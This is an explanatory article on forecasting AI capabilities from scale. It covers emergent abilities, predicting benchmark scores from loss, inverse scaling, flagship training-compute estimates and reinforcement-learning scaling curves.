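When accuracy per step rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the loss nearly halves, but the score on a 100-question test rises only from about zero to about three. From 80 to 90 per cent, the loss halves again and the score more than triples. The next halving, to 95 per cent, adds 25 points. The two after that add about 18 and 11 points, because the score is nearing 100. A steady fall in loss therefore produces a score that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Real steps are not independent, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will score higher than these figures.

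A multiple-choice score can also fall as the loss improves. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.25, and more training changes these to 0.40 and 0.45. The loss on the right answer drops from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model now picks the wrong option.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it calculated how closely the result followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When the right answer's probability was measured relative to the other options, only 40 per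 cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Forecasting a multiple-choice score also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which scaling laws for the loss do not cover.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, which did far better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better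 than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more clearly beat chance.

Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

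Wei and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability emerges could change. PaLM beat chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 were still near chance at more than twice that size, possibly because PaLM was trained on better data. They also warned that an ability might emerge and then level off. These results come from old models, and today's flagships do school arithmetic easily and solve nearly all of the much harder GPQA Diamond. The dispute is still relevant to forecasters because it concerns whether anyone can predict the next jump in ability.

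Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric, as in the ten-step example. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required every digit to be right, scores jumped with model size, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule. They also examined a list of reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 per cent occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

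Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* collected other researchers' replies to the critique. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the critique does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics or one-step tasks.

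The best evidence for Tamkin's point comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on a fixed mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems in each language, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a threshold that applies only to their text and tokens, and then climbed. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

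One continuous metric, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. But a model can lower it without learning anything about the subject. On a question with four options, a model that goes from full confidence in a wrong option to equal probabilities for all four lowers its score from 2 to 0.75, but it is still guessing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, concludes that a smooth metric settles little unless researchers also compare it with what counts as mastering the task.

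*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation, random variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Most researchers train one model per size, so they see a sudden jump when a run first lands in the successful group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error measure.

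They found a similar pattern in real language models. They scrambled the top layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and retrained them on news text with a tenth of MMLU questions mixed in. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's runs split into two groups, while every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. These models are small, and retraining a scrambled layer only approximates a complete new training run, so the size of the effect in a flagship model is unknown.

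These findings are more compatible than the argument suggests. A user who needs a correct sum experiences a real jump, but a developer who tracks partial credit can often predict it. Some tasks still show no improvement until the loss is low enough, so tests on small models can't predict the jump. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

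### Predicting scores from the loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to forecast scores directly. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They then linked two formulas. The first, a version of the Chinchilla law, predicts the loss L from compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters. The second turns the loss into an error rate:

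Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Err is the average share of wrong answers, and the researchers fit ε, k and γ to the data. As the loss falls, the last term grows and the error rate drops.

Researchers predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters across 17 tasks, using runs that took a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. The forecasts were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of the true value, depending on the training text. For four individual tasks, they were off by 2 to 82 per cent. If a model gets 30 per cent of the questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 82 per cent would put its error rate at about 55 or 5 per cent.

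The average looks so predictable partly because of how Gadre and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with 46 and kept only those on which a small model beat chance by ten points, which excludes any ability that appears only in larger models. The forecast also depended heavily on the largest model used for fitting, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without it, the error grew from 0.05 per cent to 10.64 per cent.

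Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend. The pattern also depended on the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave an irregular curve in Gadre's data and a clean one in another team's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. On one task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two sets of training data seemed better.

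Newer methods reduce the errors by using more information than the average loss. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts most tokens fairly well and the other predicts some perfectly and others badly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the probabilities that models gave to individual tokens, together with the models' past scores. After seeing the first fifth of a training run, it forecast accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual formula, a logistic curve, was off by 3.56 points even when given the true future loss. When two training set-ups competed, the network picked the eventual winner 76.6 per cent of the time. The logistic curve's error was about four times as large on model families unlike those it was fitted to as on familiar ones.

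According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with the same loss have the same abilities, even abilities nobody could predict, as long as they were pretrained on the same data. This holds across different sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens. When the data differ, the same loss no longer guarantees the same abilities, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different training text can produce different scores from the same compute. Developers rarely use the same data from one flagship to the next. Gadre and colleagues also left out post-training, so their formula doesn't cover the models that companies sell.

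### Predicting scores from other models' scores

Companies seldom publish the loss or the compute of their flagships, but anyone can test the finished models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used test scores to build scaling laws without training any new models. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Three underlying quantities accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

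The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to predict scores on harder tasks from these three quantities. They fitted it to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the curve was smooth, and scores from models barely above chance were often enough to predict where performance would rise. Predictions based on compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in advance, and four months later the predictions were still accurate for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks, which test multi-step tasks, from weaker models. This is weaker evidence because only a handful of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were held back for the test.

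Observational laws are good at estimating a new model's score on an expensive benchmark from its scores on ordinary ones. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet still requires guessing its compute and how efficiently its developer will use it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) gives some grounds for such guesses. Using 485 published models, it finds that families scale differently but are often similar enough for researchers to predict a model from one other member of its family and figures borrowed from other families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that separate skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, describe data from hundreds of models better than one overall law does. A developer's next model may therefore gain a lot in one skill and little in another.

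### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on the eleven winning tasks, which the organisers tested on models with up to 280 billion parameters. In one task, NeQA, the models had to answer questions containing a negation. In another, Resisting Correction, they had to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes.

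Many of the declines reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the eleven tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times the compute of the models tested earlier. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again with size. One task improved throughout, and four kept getting worse. The paper attributes the reversals to an easier, misleading task within the main one. On a negated question, a small model guesses, a medium-sized one ignores the "not" and scores below chance, and a large one takes the "not" into account.

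When scores that fell with model size start to rise again, they do not always recover fully. McKenzie and colleagues found that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on NeQA, Resisting Correction and a third task, Memo Trap, which asks for a new ending to a famous phrase. On prompt injection, in which the text a model is working on contains instructions it should ignore, scores first improved with size and then declined. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to keep growing. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and today's flagships have had far more post-training, which may have changed the pattern.

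A more recent comparison suggests that inverse scaling persists among open models on a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7 per cent) on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66.1 per cent on these problems and the large ones 41.5 per cent. The paper treats the small models' lead on all 115 as a sign of a systematic effect, but the researchers chose the problems because small models led on them. Some problems would have made the list by chance, and only new answers to the same questions could show how many.

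## Do new flagships use more training compute than the models they replace?

Scaling laws are a reason to expect better flagships only if training compute keeps growing. OpenAI used about a hundred times more compute for each whole-numbered generation up to GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Since early 2025, some flagships have used ten times the compute of their predecessors and others less than a tenth, and scores have risen in both cases.

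Training compute here means only the compute used in the final training run. Developers also run many smaller experiments to decide how to train the final model, and these used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### Disclosed and estimated figures

Few developers now publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it. If a developer has published the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), Epoch AI can use the formula C = 6ND. Otherwise it may be able to estimate compute from roughly how many chips the developer used and for how long. As a last resort, it has inferred compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this last method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the true 1.0 × 10^24. Because this method assumes that scores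 rise with compute, its estimates can't be used to test whether they do.

According to *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI labels each estimate by its margin of error at 90 per cent confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. The compute figures below, except GPT-3's, come from Epoch AI's main table, and the scores are on its capability scale. "Derived" means outsiders calculated the figure from details the developer published.

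| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous model | Basis and label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | | Disclosed | |
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | Estimated, Likely | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 18 | Estimated, Likely | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 0.17 | Estimated, Speculative | 150.0 |
| Llama 2 70B (Jul 2023) | 8.1 × 10^23 | | Derived, Confident | 113.6 |
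| Llama 3 70B (Apr 2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 10 | Derived, Confident | 122.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Jul 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 | Disclosed, Confident | 129.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Apr 2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.06 | Derived, Likely | 133.0 |
| Grok 2 (Dec 2024) | 3.0 × 10^25 | | Estimated, Confident | 130.8 |
| Grok 3 (Feb 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 12 | Estimated, Likely | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 (Jul 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | Estimated, Speculative | 146.9 |
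| DeepSeek V3 (Dec 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | | Derived, Confident | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (Dec 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 | Derived, Likely | 146.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (Apr 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.3 | Derived, Likely | 149.2 |

The gain in score has little to do with how much compute increased. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 12 times as much compute for Grok 3 as for Grok 2 and gained 8.3 points. It used perhaps 1.4 times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, with most of the increase going to extra reinforcement learning, and gained 7.8 points.

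Anthropic's models show the same mismatch, though the figures are less certain. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, over four times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4 scored only 1.2 points higher. The main table has no compute figure for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, for Claude Opus 4 and its successors, or for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini flagships, so outsiders can't extend the comparison to most of the models now on sale.

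### GPT-4.5, the biggest step in pretraining

GPT-4.5 is the clearest test of what a much larger pretraining run can do on its own, because OpenAI did not train it to reason at length before answering. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for a tenfold jump and had to spread the training over several computer clusters because no single one was large enough. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much training compute as GPT-4, although its earlier list, which inferred GPT-4.5's compute from benchmark scores, implied only three times as much.

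GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points above the latest snapshot of GPT-4o, a gap well outside the 90 per cent intervals. In OpenAI's launch results, it also answered 62.5 per cent of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released all eight within eight months, so differences in training methods should be small. Extrapolating this trend from GPT-4, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as predicted or slightly better.

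Epoch AI's scores allow a similar check. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes on the same day. Scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, and by about 5 points per tenfold increase between the 70-billion and 405-billion models. At those rates, a model trained with 18 times GPT-4's compute should score 6 to 16 points above GPT-4. The range is wide partly because the smallest Llama model's score is very uncertain. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above GPT-4.

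GPT-4.5 was still poorly received. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the GPT-4o prices Lockwood gives. Four weeks before GPT-4.5, OpenAI had released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that scored 3.9 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" (a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and saw this as "a big disaster".

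On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July. It said GPT-4.1 was as good or better on many important tasks, and much cheaper and faster. Extra pretraining had improved GPT-4.5, but within two months OpenAI had matched GPT-4.5's score on Epoch AI's scale with a far cheaper model.

### GPT-5, a higher score from less compute

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, and GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher. Estimates labeled "Speculative" can be off by a factor of 30, so the two models' ranges overlap, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more.

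Epoch AI explains that until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then worked out how to improve models by scaling up reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could do as well with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training was still so cheap that tripling it added little to the total cost, yet it improved the model at least as much as tripling pretraining.

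OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slow and expensive, suitable training tasks were scarce, and competitors were pressing it, especially Anthropic in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

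The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on base models from the GPT-4o period, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. OpenAI has never confirmed this. If the claim is right, most of OpenAI's progress between mid-2024 and the end of 2025 came without a new generation of pretraining.

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. OpenAI has not published enough information to check this. It attributes GPT-6 Astra partly to large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that the model trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations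 a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, 100,000 chips would match the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5 in about six weeks. OpenAI could therefore easily have used more compute than it did for GPT-4.5, but the length of the run is not public.

### Llama 4 and the missing Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta announced three Llama 4 models and released two of them, Scout and Maverick. Maverick used about a seventeenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored 4 points higher, but it was still behind its competitors. Two weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had updated its V3 model, which used a similar amount of compute to Maverick and scored 4 points more.

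The third model, Behemoth, was supposed to be the flagship. Meta was still training it and said it had nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for any given token. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests, but Epoch AI judged that it did not clearly outperform the best competing models. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and Meta never released it.

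Behemoth used only about 1.4 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which would add one or two points at the Llama 3.1 rates. It is therefore weak evidence that scaling had stopped working, though it is sometimes presented as proof. Any larger gain would have had to come mostly from better methods, and Meta's methods were then behind DeepSeek's. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 152.6, nearly 20 points above Maverick. Epoch AI has no compute figure for it.

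### Better scores from the same compute

DeepSeek's models come closest to a controlled experiment, because the company publishes their weights and describes how it trains them. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that December's V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24. R1 scored 142.0 and V3.2 scored 146.5, and their 90 per cent intervals do not overlap. At the Llama 3.1 rates, 5 per cent more compute would add about a quarter of a point at most, so nearly all of the gain came from something else.

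DeepSeek built both models on versions of the base model it had pretrained for V3. The company made V3.2 cheaper to run on long texts by changing how the model processes earlier parts of its input, and trained it with more reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of these changes, but it rules out a larger training run as the explanation.

Other pairs of models show the same thing. In each of the following cases, Epoch AI gives the later release the same compute as the earlier one, or nearly so:

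| Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek V3, March 2025 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 6 | 4.5 |
| GLM-4.6, September 2025 | GLM-4.7, December 2025 | 3 | 2.7 |

Qwen is Alibaba's model family, and GLM belongs to Z.ai, another Chinese company. Identical compute figures may partly reflect bookkeeping, since Epoch AI may carry a base model's compute over to later versions without adding all of the new post-training. By contrast, DeepSeek used 2.3 times as much compute on V4-Pro as on V3.2 and gained only 2.8 points in five months.

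### Why scores and compute come apart

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, as developers find better architectures, optimisers and training recipes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on standard collections of text halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval, five to fourteen months). At that rate, a developer with a constant budget would have had the equivalent of 2.8 times as much compute each year (range, 1.8 to 5.3 times).

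Newer models suggest at least as wide a range of efficiency gains. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By July 2024, three open models had come within two points of it with much less compute. Llama 3.1 70B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Qwen2-72B used 3.0 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24. These figures imply that efficiency improved 2-fold, 5-fold and 14-fold a year respectively. The estimate of GPT-4's compute could be off by a factor of ten, which would change all three rates.

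Better training data is one source of this progress. Microsoft trained Phi-4, released in December 2024, largely on text that other models had written, much of it in the style of textbooks. It used 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, only slightly more than Llama 2 70B, and scored 17.5 points higher. It also matched Grok 2, which had used about 30 times as much. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because textbook-style text is good preparation for exam-style tests. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute of a larger model that generated its data, which these figures leave out.

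Mixture-of-experts models save compute in a different way. They divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Training compute then depends on the number of parameters used for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take about 24 times as much compute. The dense model would perform better, so the saving at equal performance is less than 24-fold.

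Some developers train on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, to get a smaller model that costs less to run. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023) added the running cost to the calculation and found that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. They also trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling.

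Meta trained Llama 3 70B, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP under the 6ND formula. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.930 for this model. A model with 186 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, would reach the same loss with 58 per cent of the training compute, but would need about 2.7 times as much compute to run.

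Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves 2.3 × 10^11 operations per token. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, or 11 billion requests of a thousand tokens each. The numbers are rough, since the formula is least accurate for models this far from the balanced split. Still, more training compute need not mean a much lower loss, because it can go toward a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

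### How much each part contributes

GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. The Llama 3.1 rates, 5 and 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, can be used to roughly divide up this gain. The same rates can be applied to algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, which over 29 months is equivalent to using about 12 times as much compute.

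| Source of the gain | Points, at the low rate | Points, at the high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 times as much training compute | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Better pretraining methods | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| Everything else, chiefly post-training and thinking time | 15.8 | 4.2 |

On these assumptions, extra compute accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the gain. Compute's share was much larger before 2024. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement up to 2023 to compute and the rest to algorithms. GPT-4.5 fits the older pattern, because its extra compute alone could explain most or all of its gain over GPT-4.

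This division of the gain is very uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute "Speculative", and the true figure could be ten times higher. If it were, the contribution of compute would rise by 5 to 12 points, and the high rate would leave no gain to attribute to post-training. The categories also overlap, since better data improves both pretraining and post-training. Finally, the rates come from three models of one family, all much weaker than GPT-5.

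## How do reasoning training and thinking time change the picture?

Much of the progress that training compute can't explain comes from two newer uses of compute, reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers and longer thinking by the finished model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* credits o1's lead over GPT-4o in science and mathematics to reasoning training rather than a much larger training budget.

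Reasoning training and thinking time each have their own scaling curve. Thinking time also complicates comparisons between versions, because the same model now scores differently at each effort setting.

### How the reward loop works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical training loop. The model gets 48 maths problems and writes 16 attempts at each. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the problem's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in positive attempts more likely and those in negative attempts less likely, then repeats the process with the next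 batch of problems.

A problem teaches the model nothing when all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, because every attempt's score then equals the average. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Reinforcement learning (RL) also gives the model only one score for an attempt of several thousand tokens, while pretraining corrects it at every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

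If long attempts succeed more often than short ones, training makes long attempts more common. Longer answers cost more to serve, so some developers discourage them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a penalty for thinking time. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as its reasoning grew longer again.

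### What the training curves look like

OpenAI published the first well-known curves with o1 in September 2024. Two charts showed its AIME score rising in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, one against RL compute and the other against thinking time. The compute axes had no numbers, but a later version showed that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Ord compared the slopes and found that a hundred times as much thinking raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL training alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

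OpenAI's April 2025 chart for o3 supports this estimate. OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1. On the chart, the AIME score rises from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in compute, three for o1 and one more for o3, or roughly 15 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI did not say which compute the axis measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that it must be RL compute, since a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute could hardly have scored 25 per cent.

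A straight line cannot continue forever, because no model can score more than 100 per cent. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 2, close to the 2.01 they found for their best recipe in one comparison, the model has 10 per cent of the gain at a third of C_mid, 90 per cent at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times.

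They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and it closely predicted the next 50,000. In a comparison of published recipes, theirs had the highest ceiling, at 61 per cent of problems solved. That ceiling applies only to this model and recipe. More exact arithmetic in the model's last layer raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and allowing longer answers also raised it. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, needed a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the small one.

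In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran RL on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using over 50,000 maths problems. They found that the share of problems a model gets wrong follows a power law, falling in proportion to compute raised to the power −k. Larger models had a larger k, so their failure rates fell faster, but this advantage levelled off beyond about 32 billion parameters. If k were 0.1, three tenfold increases in compute would cut a failure rate of 50 per cent to 40, 32 and 25 per cent. The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks slowly enough that a short stretch of the curve looks like a straight line.

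Researchers can rarely tell from the data which curve is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code began to flatten, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for maths tests held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

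Developers still report straight-line gains in their newest models. Meta shows them for Muse Spark, and Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed MAI-Thinking-1's training to produce them over many thousands of steps. Companies choose which curves to publish, so this is weak evidence that the gains are far from levelling off.

| What changes | With more | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Parameters, tokens or compute | Power law, falling towards a floor |
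| Share of maths problems a model gets wrong (Tan and colleagues) | RL compute | Power law |
| AIME score of o1 and o3 | RL compute | Straight line against the logarithm of compute, over a 10,000-fold increase |
| Share of maths problems one model solves with one recipe (Khatri and colleagues) | RL compute | S-curve that flattens at a ceiling |
| AIME score of o1 | Thinking time | Straight line against the logarithm of thinking time, over a 100-fold increase |

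Pretraining still matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study pretraining and RL under controlled conditions. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after a given amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each further increase in RL compute. Chess is far simpler than language, but the advantage of larger models in Tan's experiments is consistent with these results.

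RL may also mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do. In Cheng's experiments, maths training usually raised the share of problems a model solved on its first try, but often lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model had rarely solved, both rates rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first try and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 tries.

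### How much further can reinforcement learning scale?

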